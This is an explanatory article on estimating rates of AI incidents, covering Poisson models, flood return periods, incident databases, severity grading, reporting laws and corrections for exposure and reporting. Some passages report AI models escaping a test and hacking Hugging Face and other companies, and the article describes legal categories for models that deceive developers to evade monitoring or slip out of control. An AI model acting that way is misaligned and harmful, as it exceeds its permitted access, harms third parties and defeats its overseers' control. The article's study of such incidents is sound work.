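# Estimating How Often Serious AI Incidents Will Occur

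## Forecasting rates and forecasting dates

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually estimate dates, such as when an AI system will first be able to do any office job as well as a person. Insurers, flood engineers and safety regulators tend to estimate rates instead, such as how many hazardous events of a given size to expect in a year. Applied to AI, this means estimating how many incidents of a given severity to expect per year.

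A milestone forecast answers the question about dates by giving a probability distribution over the date on which AI first reaches a stated capability. The *Asterisk* magazine article *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a typical way to collect these forecasts. Katja Grace's survey asked AI experts to name, for each of 32 milestones, the years in which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having reached it, and those three years give a rough outline of the expert's full distribution.

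Forecasts of incident rates start from counts of past incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *AI incident forecasting*, a post by the winners of a forecasting hackathon, fitted statistical models to the same database and predicted that incidents could rise 6 to 11 times within five years, or about 43% to 62% a year. The rise from 2024 to 2025 was 55%, which is within that range. But the number of reports also grows when journalists pay more attention, so these counts may not show how quickly the danger itself increased.

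### The vocabulary of rates

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm, though databases and laws differ on which events count. *Severity* is the size of the harm, measured in deaths, in money or on a graded scale. The *event rate*, written λ (lambda), is the expected number of incidents above a stated severity per unit of time.

The severity threshold belongs to the definition, because "20 a year" means nothing until somebody says 20 of what. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems have a part in 20 fatal accidents a year, and that one in fifty of those accidents kills ten or more people. Then the rate of fatal accidents is 20 a year and the rate of accidents with at least ten deaths is 20 × 1/50 = 0.4 a year. In general, the rate at or above a severity s is the total rate times the share of incidents that reach s:

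λ(s) = λ × P(severity ≥ s)

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or tasks given to AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal). The term comes from epidemiology. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and includes it in the wording of every question. One question is in how many conversations per calendar year an AI system encourages, or fails to discourage, a US user who seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The exposure is all the conversations in which US users seek such support, and the events are the bad replies.

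Dividing events by exposure gives *harm per exposure*, so that

λ = exposure × harm per exposure

If one conversation in ten million ends in serious harm and people hold two billion conversations a year, the rate is 200 a year. If the number of conversations doubles, the rate rises to 400, even though each conversation is as safe as before. To set prices, insurers need to know both the risk per conversation and the number of conversations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, calculates a customer's expected loss as severity times probability times usage.

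A rate can be easier to picture when converted to a return period or an exceedance probability. The *return period* is the average time between events at or above a given severity. It equals 1/λ when the rate is constant, so the accidents with ten or more deaths in the example, at 0.4 a year, have a return period of two and a half years. The *exceedance probability* is the chance that at least one event reaches a given severity within a stated period. Users of the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus already estimate exceedance probabilities for AI, though not usually under that name. For example, *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post comparing such forecasts, includes a question on whether an AI-related disaster will kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage before 2070.

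### The Poisson process

Converting a rate into a probability requires a model of how events are distributed over time. The simplest is the *Poisson process*, which assumes that the rate is constant, that events occur one at a time, and that they are independent, so an incident today does not change the chance of another tomorrow.

The central formula follows in a few steps. Cut a period of t years into n very short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of no event in that slice is 1 − λt/n. Because the slices are independent, the chance of no event in any of them is that number multiplied by itself n times, (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−λt), where e is the constant 2.718… The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

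P(at least one event in t years) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The same model gives the chance of exactly k events as e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!. At 0.4 accidents a year, the expected number over five years is two. The chance of none is about 14%, of exactly one 27%, of exactly two 27%, and of three or more 32%. Even a forecaster who knew the rate perfectly and predicted two accidents would be wrong nearly three times in four.

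Many fields work with a yearly probability p in place of a rate. If each year is an independent trial, the chance of at least one year with an event in n years is

P(at least one in n years) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The two versions are related by p = 1 − e^(−λ). For rare events, p and λ are almost equal and people use them interchangeably, but they diverge as events become more common. At a rate of three a year, p is 95%, and at thirty a year it is practically 100%.

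The Poisson formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, and AI incidents fit neither assumption well. Trout and colleagues point out that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect can cause losses for many customers at once. Incidents then cluster. The long-run average may still be right, but very quiet years and very bad years will both be more common than the formula predicts. The assumption of a constant rate fits AI even less well than the assumption of independence.

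### The hundred-year flood

Floods are the standard example, partly because an insurance system depends on estimates of how often they occur. In the 1960s the United States government based its National Flood Insurance Program on the flood that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded at a given place in any one year. This flood has a return period of 100 years, so it is popularly called the "100-year flood".

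USGS's *100-Year Flood* (2010), a poster from the US Geological Survey, asks what this means for somebody with a 30-year mortgage on a house in the flood zone. The chance of escaping in one year is 0.99. The chance of escaping thirty years running is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. That leaves about a 26% chance of at least one flood before the mortgage ends. (The Poisson version, 1 − e^(−0.3), gives 25.9%.)

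A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, even if one happened the year before. Over any particular hundred years, there is a 37% chance of no such flood, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. People often misread the name to mean that the flood comes once a century, and that after one such flood a town is safe for the next 99 years.

Real rivers are just as irregular. On the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS measured the gaps between "10-year floods" over 98 years. The gaps averaged about ten years but ranged from 4 to 28. The agency now prefers "1-percent annual exceedance probability flood" to "100-year flood". The phrase is clumsier, but as USGS's *Floods* explains, it reminds people that one rare flood does not make another less likely soon after.

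Water managers use the size of the 100-year flood for planning even though it is only an estimate. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS put it at 44,300 cubic feet per second, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,600 to 56,400.

### Turning a date into a rate, and back

The two kinds of forecast look unrelated, yet each converts into the other. Let T be the time until the first event. Saying that the first event has happened by time t is the same as saying that at least one event has happened by then, so a constant rate gives

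P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

This is the *exponential distribution*. Its average is 1/λ, the return period, and its median is shorter, about 0.69/λ, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

A probability over a period can also be converted into a rate. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that something will happen within five years, setting 1 − e^(−5λ) equal to 0.5 gives λ = 0.693/5, or about 0.14 a year. The table lists this rate with some others.

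| Constant rate (events per year) | Return period | Chance of at least one in 1 year | In 5 years | In 30 years | Median wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 1.0% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 69 years |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 9.5% | 39% | 95% | 6.9 years |
| 0.14 | 7.2 years | 13% | 50% | 98% | 5 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% | 8 months |

With a constant rate, the 50% figure determines the whole curve, and the forecaster may not believe the rest of it. A rate of 0.14 per year implies a 10% chance within nine months and a 90% chance only after nearly 17 years. It also implies that if five years pass and nothing happens, the chance for the next five is still 50%. That is reasonable for floods but odd for a technology that thousands of people are working to build, since each year should bring the goal closer or show that it was harder than it looked.

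Some forecasters have nonetheless started from something close to a constant rate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a 2021 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who deliberately ignored nearly everything known about how AI works. In its simplest form, the model treats each year as one trial at building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly, AI that matches people in all areas), with the same unknown chance of success each time. Other versions count trials by growth in computing power or research effort. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, or about 0.6% a year over fifteen years. He listed the constant chance per trial among the model's main weaknesses, and the estimate is now of historical interest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that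 estimated dates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models, and that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years.

A rate that varies over time removes the oddity. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance within two years, 50% within five and 90% within fifteen. The matching rates are about 0.05 a year for the first two years, 0.20 for the next three and 0.16 for the ten after that. Statisticians call this a *hazard rate*, and any smooth distribution over dates has one. The conversion therefore loses no information mathematically, provided the rate can vary.

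A date forecast leaves out everything after the first event. This doesn't matter for a milestone, such as the first time an AI system does X, because it happens only once, but incidents recur. If one country expects three serious incidents a year and another expects thirty, the wait for the first is short in both, and a hospital or an insurer can learn almost nothing from it about the difference between them. Incidents also vary in size, and a date for "the first AI incident that kills somebody" doesn't distinguish one death from a thousand. A full rate forecast does, because it gives a separate λ for each severity.

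### Two claims and an objection

The case for putting more effort into forecasting rates rests on the claims that rates are easier to forecast correctly than dates and that rate forecasts are useful. Neither claim has a standard statement in the literature. One could be true without the other, since a forecast may be easy to get right and still be useless.

One claim is that rates are easier to estimate well than dates. Incidents supply evidence every month, while a milestone forecast can be checked only once. Milestone forecasters also have disagreements that more data has not resolved. According to the 2026 review, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. But the methods for estimating AI incident rates are also new, and the record is short. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu,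 Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that forecasting incidents is established practice in aviation, epidemiology and cybersecurity, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent. USGS wants at least ten years of data before it will estimate a river's return periods, and ChatGPT came out only in 2022.

The other claim is that rates are more useful for decisions. The 1% flood, for example, is a frequency that a government could write into an insurance programme. Milestone forecasts have often lacked such a connection. The forecaster Nuño Sempere complained in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that AI forecasting questions "haven't been tied to specific decisions" in a way that would make them very valuable. But his complaint is about how people had chosen their questions, and it would apply equally to a badly chosen question about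 rates. Some decisions clearly do depend on dates, such as how soon a safeguard has to be ready.

The main objection to both claims is that AI changes too fast for past frequencies to hold. Insurers usually approach a new hazard by offering limited cover, collecting claims, and extending the cover as their risk models improve. Trout and colleagues, writing from inside the insurance business, argue that this will fail for advanced AI because the length of task that AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. By the time an insurer has gathered one year of claims, the agents it covers can take on tasks about eight times as long. Incidents also seem to be getting more severe. In 2022 the typical case was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2025 and 2026 families were bringing wrongful-death suits.

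Rivers have a mild form of the same problem, since a new dam or suburb changes how often they flood. Hydrologists respond by re-estimating the flood rate, and they have decades to do so. Trout and colleagues still want insurers to calculate expected losses for AI, but propose using performance tests of the current system in place of the claims history that an insurer would normally wait for.

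## What counts as a serious AI incident and who records it

Besides the severity threshold, an incident rate depends on decisions about which events qualify and where one event ends and the next begins. The organisations and governments that record AI harm have made these decisions differently. The two main public records differ by a factor of about ten in how many incidents they contain.

Whether a forecaster counts a 2026 hack as a serious AI incident depends on whose definition they use. In the hack, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California's AI safety law did not cover it, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Whether the European Union's AI Act did is disputed. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*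 (2026) that OpenAI had to report the hack. Hennis is less sure in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026).

### Two public records

Anybody can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors then check whether AI was involved enough for it to qualify. The editors don't wait for a court to establish the facts, and most of their titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly". Near harms count too, even if nobody was hurt. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), for example, includes a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic.

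The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and uses a more formal definition. In the version that Perset and Aranda (2024) set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

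- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

This definition is very broad. Training a model on copyrighted text can qualify, as can damage to a company's reputation. But the harm must have happened. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is a *hazard*, a category in which Perset and Aranda include near misses. The robotaxi in the wrong lane is therefore an incident under the AIID's rules and a hazard under the OECD's.

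AIM selects its entries automatically, without human editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Finally, another model compares the new event with the ten most similar entries already in AIM to determine whether it belongs with one of them.

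AIM collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event, so AIM may count an incident twice if a lawsuit brings it back into the news.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) also lists items that are neither accidents nor near misses. Of its 17 newest entries in mid-September 2026, eight were hazards, and all eight were warnings, worries or pledges rather than near misses. One was a speech by China's minister of state security about foreign espionage. Two others, both dated 12 September, concerned calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. The nine incidents included a battle between two naval drones and Iowa's plans for spending a legal settlement with Meta. Tracking all of this may be reasonable for a monitor of "media discourse", as the page describes AIM, but forecasters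 can't get an accident rate by dividing the total number of entries by the number of years.

### The counts, and why they change

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that AIM recorded 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month, excluding hazards. AIM therefore records about as many incidents in a month as the AIID does in a year. Some of the gap comes from their different definitions, and some from AIM's use of software, which can process far more news than the AIID's few editors can read.

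Both records have running totals for 2026. The AI Incident Database (AIID) numbers its entries in the order editors add them. Atherton counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July, and the entry numbers between those periods imply 109 from February to April. By 19 September the newest AIID entry was number 1697, and its *Chatbot developers* list, which covers cases involving those companies, includes number 1783.

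AIM's total is less steady. It fell from about 17,629 incidents and hazards, when the newest event was from 14 September 2026, to about 17,048, when the newest was from 16 September. OECD gives no reason on the page, but it has been reclassifying everything from before November 2024 with its current method, which could explain the drop.

The AIID's totals for past years also change, usually upwards, because editors keep adding old events. Among the first 122 entries of the May to July batch, 47 concern events from before 2026, including 37 from 2025, four from 2024 and one from 2020. These additions would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 399 and the 2024 total to 237, so the growth from 2024 to 2025 would be 68% instead of 55%. The AIID had already added several Croatian cases from 2023 and 2024 that spring.

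Which incidents get added depends partly on what an editor happens to look into. After noticing AI-generated fakes around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched earlier coverage for local cases that the international press had missed, which produced a large cluster of entries from one small country. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Editors have also had the least time to fill in the most recent year, so anyone who fits a trend to these counts is relying on a figure for that year that will probably grow.

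### One entry, one victim or eight thousand

Incident 1482 in the AIID is a $13,000 extortion scam in which a caller reportedly used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a Washington man's daughter. In Incident 1585, which also counts as one incident, the chat platform Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images.

The OECD's AIM has the same problem on a larger scale. One entry covers about 1,200 people who appeared in deepfake pornography on 12 websites, and another covers a face-search company that left over 9 million facial images exposed.

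Editors must also decide whether to record related events as one incident or several. A single AIID entry covers Waymo robotaxis that drove into closed construction zones in two states. But when scammers sent AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to two Florida households and asked for money for the vet, the AIID has a separate entry for each household.

The right unit depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for faults to fix would want one entry per fault, however many people it hurt, while an insurer that pays each claimant would count claimants. For the severity-dependent rate λ(s), the natural solution is to count each event once and record the number of victims as its size. The voice scam then has a size of one household and the Discord case 8,000 people, so only the Discord case counts towards the rate of events with at least 1,000 victims. This requires somebody to record the number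 of victims consistently, and news reports often omit it.

### Grading severity

The counts also give a graduation ceremony at which an AI system misread names (Incident 1503) the same weight as a death. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* is an attempt to add severity ratings, using a language model to classify 1,600 AIID entries. The Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* sets out a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and ten types of harm, such as physical harm, property damage and financial loss. The model also writes a short justification for each decision, which the AI Incident Database describes as a way to trace mistakes.

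The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of the model's grades. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of ten incidents and graded them separately, using the same instructions as the model. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on consensus grades, which the team compared with the grades from eight language models.

The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which equals 1 when two graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It penalises a large disagreement (a 1 against a 4) much more than a small one (a 2 against a 3). The two humans' kappa on severity was 0.31, which is usually labelled "fair". Several models agreed with the consensus at least that well. This is encouraging about the models, but it doesn't show that the grades are reliable, because the two experts often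 disagreed about how bad an event was even with the same documents and instructions.

Small grading errors also distort estimates most at the top of the scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 400 incidents deserve a 4 or 5, and that the grader identifies all 10 but also wrongly gives those scores to 3% of the other 390. That adds about 12 false cases, so the estimated rate of severe incidents more than doubles. The MIT team notes that language models sometimes bunch their ratings in a narrow band of the scale, which could have the opposite effect and hide the worst events.

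There are few severe events to grade. Of the first 122 titles in the AIID's May to July batch, only seven plainly describe a killing, a suicide or a fatal crash in which AI allegedly played a part. Judging roughly from the titles, most of the database seems to be about fraud, fakes and errors. The ten pilot incidents covered a range of topics, with no special attention to severity, so they provide very little evidence about accuracy at grades 4 and 5. The team plans a larger study and will then reclassify the whole database with a newer model, so past severity grades, like past counts, may change.

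### What the law requires companies to report

Legal definitions matter because a reporting law can make companies disclose events that have not been made public and so cannot appear in a public database.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident" is nearly the same, because Perset and Aranda aligned it with a draft of the Act.

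Two other articles set out the duty to report. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, to report to a national authority. This duty was originally due to begin in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules it depends on.

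The EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such cases, and some argue that its exemption for research excludes them.

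California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
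2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk here is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Summaries often shorten the threshold. An analysis for the California State Assembly gives it as "more than 50 deaths", which leaves out serious injuries and would produce a lower incident rate.

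The four kinds vary widely in severity, since the second requires a disaster, the first and third require one injured person, and the fourth requires no harm at all. A hack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can qualify only as the fourth kind, and only if the model deceived its developer. This is probably why the Hugging Face hack fell outside the law. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the gap a mistake. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably also fall outside the law, though the AIID contains several such cases and the OECD's definition of a serious incident could include them.

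New York's RAISE Act copies California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is how quickly developers must report. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours after it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

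| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | No publication required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No publication required |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
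| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

For now, outsiders can learn almost nothing from these reports. Both states exempt them from public records requests, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists public access among the law's open questions. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

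Even then, the figures will need careful reading. California's summary will cover the incidents officials reviewed since the previous summary, which may not be the incidents that happened that year. The law does not require officials to break the total down by kind, so a deceptive model and a mass-casualty attack could each appear as one incident. A developer may also have to report the same event in California, New York and the EU, so adding the totals could count it three times, and there will be no names or details to help anybody spot the duplicates.

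## From recorded incidents to rates: reporting and exposure

A database contains only the incidents that somebody noticed, connected with AI and wrote about. The number it records in a year therefore depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

The event rate λ is the number of incidents that actually happen, which equals exposure times harm per exposure. The *reporting rate* is the share of those incidents that end up in a given record, and it differs from record to record. A forecaster has to divide a record's count by its reporting rate to get λ, and then divide λ by exposure to find out whether the technology is becoming safer.

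In this invented example, the count doubles while a chatbot gets safer:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 250 million | × 2.5 |
| Serious harms per million conversations | 4 | 2 | × 0.5 |
| Serious harms | 400 | 500 | × 1.25 |
| Share reported | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 | × 2 |

Each conversation has become half as dangerous, but people use the chatbot so much more that the number of harms has risen by a quarter. A journalist who looked only at the database would report that incidents had doubled.

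Something similar seems to have happened with self-driving cars. Companies must report certain crashes to the US road safety regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues found that these reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance self-driving cars drove each year rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million over the same period. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

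The mileage for 2025 is a rough estimate. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the total for Waymo, the largest operator, to the whole industry, using the average of two figures for Waymo's share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The 49% figure alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, and the 68% figure about 7.5. Both rates are below 9.4, so the fall looks real, but its size is uncertain.

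### What gets reported

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it, and get the record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If 60% of the incidents that reach each step pass it, fewer than 5% of all incidents enter the database.

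Some kinds of harm are much more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user will probably enter the databases if the user's post about it goes viral, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the AIID defines an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, rarely appear in it.

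The AIID also depends on a small number of people. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. A few busy contributors could noticeably change the count by starting or stopping submitting.

The reporting rate matters less for trends than for totals. If a database captures 5% of incidents in each of two years, the 5% cancels out when a forecaster compares the years, which is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer to estimate trends. But this works only if the reporting rate stays the same. In the chatbot example it rose from 5% to 8%, which would have raised the count by 60% even if nothing else had changed. Public interest in AI has grown a lot since 2022, so it is doubtful that the reporting rate has stayed constant for counts that come from the press.

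Researchers can sometimes measure a reporting rate with a survey. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, there would be about 20 times as many victims as complaints. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and covered fraud in general rather than fraud that uses AI.

Another method, which epidemiologists call *capture–recapture*, compares two databases. Suppose one has 200 incidents of some kind, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database then contains 60 of the second one's 150, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all such incidents, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. This works only if appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. The main AI databases draw on much the same news coverage, so they miss many of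 the same incidents. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

### Press reports against mandatory reports

California offers a rare chance to compare a press-based count with a fuller one. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the DMV's collision reports with the AIID's entries on self-driving cars.

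The monthly counts in the two records were barely related, with a correlation of 0.123 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. Slow reporting by the press doesn't explain the weak correlation. When Abraham and colleagues shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

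Abraham and colleagues also tried a coarser comparison, borrowed from public health. During an epidemic, officials often can't trust exact case counts, but they can still judge whether the disease is emerging, spreading fast or holding steady. Abraham and colleagues defined six such phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They used a simple rule to assign each month to a phase, based on its number of incidents and the recent trend.

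Applied to each record separately, the rule gave the same phase in only 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, the unweighted version of the measure that the MIT team used for severity grades, was

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The paper gives the comparison period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. The start date is probably wrong, because the percentages fit a total of 85 months (13 matching months out of 85 is 15.3%).

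The phase test was also harsher than it looks, because the two records could not match in 46 of the 85 months. The AIID had no incidents in those months, so the rule classed them as "no evidenced occurrence", while the DMV had at least one collision in every month. In the other 39 months, agreement was better but still poor, with the two records matching 13 times (33%), against about 21% expected by chance.

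Part of the mismatch comes from definitions rather than reporting. The AIID set included Tesla cars under human supervision, incidents outside California and a 2017 wildfire incident involving the navigation app Waze. But definitions can't explain why the two records moved in opposite directions when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the DMV's record, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In the AIID, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following months, so anyone who relied on it could have concluded that the suspension had increased incidents. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a surge in coverage.

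### Correcting for delay and exposure

Because entries arrive late, the most recent months always look too quiet. The usual remedy is *nowcasting*, which scales up recent counts using past delays:

estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by now

Suppose a database has six incidents from last month, and in past months it had recorded 30% of the month's incidents by this stage. The estimated total for last month is then 6 / 0.3 = 20. This estimate is shaky because one more entry would raise it by more than three.

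Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents and 17 days for deepfake incidents (those involving realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI) since 2021. They corrected the last six months of the self-driving series and the last four of the deepfake series, multiplying the count for the newest deepfake month by at most five. The method assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. This assumption fails when AIID editors search for old cases, as they did after the Kosovo election.

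Reporting delays can reverse an apparent trend. Abraham and colleagues found that the self-driving cases declined when dated by when reports appeared, but rose by about 44% every three years when dated by when the incidents happened. They suspect that the rise reflects growing visibility as the industry expanded.

The next correction is for exposure. Statisticians usually make it by adding an *exposure offset* to a regression model:

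log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + log(exposure)

The model assumes that doubling exposure doubles the number of incidents, so b measures only how incidents per unit of exposure change over time. If b is zero, incidents are growing at the same rate as exposure.

For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea. They divided each month's AIID incidents by that month's miles and fitted a straight line. Their mileage data covered December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Monthly incidents were flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Over four years, that would be a fall of about 1.1 per million miles, which is large relative to the average of 1.67.

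The fall was not statistically significant, however (p = 0.274). If there were no real trend, random variation would still produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, accounts for the number of incidents. That may well be true, but 39 incidents are too few to show it.

Dividing by miles also does not correct for the reporting rate. AIID incidents per mile equal harmful incidents per mile times the share that the AIID records, so the figure would fall if the cars became safer or if journalists lost interest in minor crashes. The federal crash reports for 2024 and 2025 are better evidence of improvement because companies have to file them regardless of press interest.

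Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models can't identify the phase of a risk from press-based data, and that expert panels should do it with the models' help. As a demonstration, they read the AIID's reports and picked out the turning points for self-driving cars in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. These choices are sensible, but turning points are easy to find in hindsight. A fairer test would ask experts to identify them as they happen.

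### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Most AI harms have no measure of exposure equivalent to the miles a car is driven. Abraham and colleagues' second case was deepfakes, whose makers are often anonymous and which no authority counts. As a proxy for exposure, they used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can star projects that interest them. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use.

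They used this total as the exposure offset in a model of the AIID's 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The model also included Google searches for "deepfake" to account for public attention. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.121).

The database can also generate news coverage, which may prompt more people to submit cases. Abraham and colleagues recount that a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and that four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

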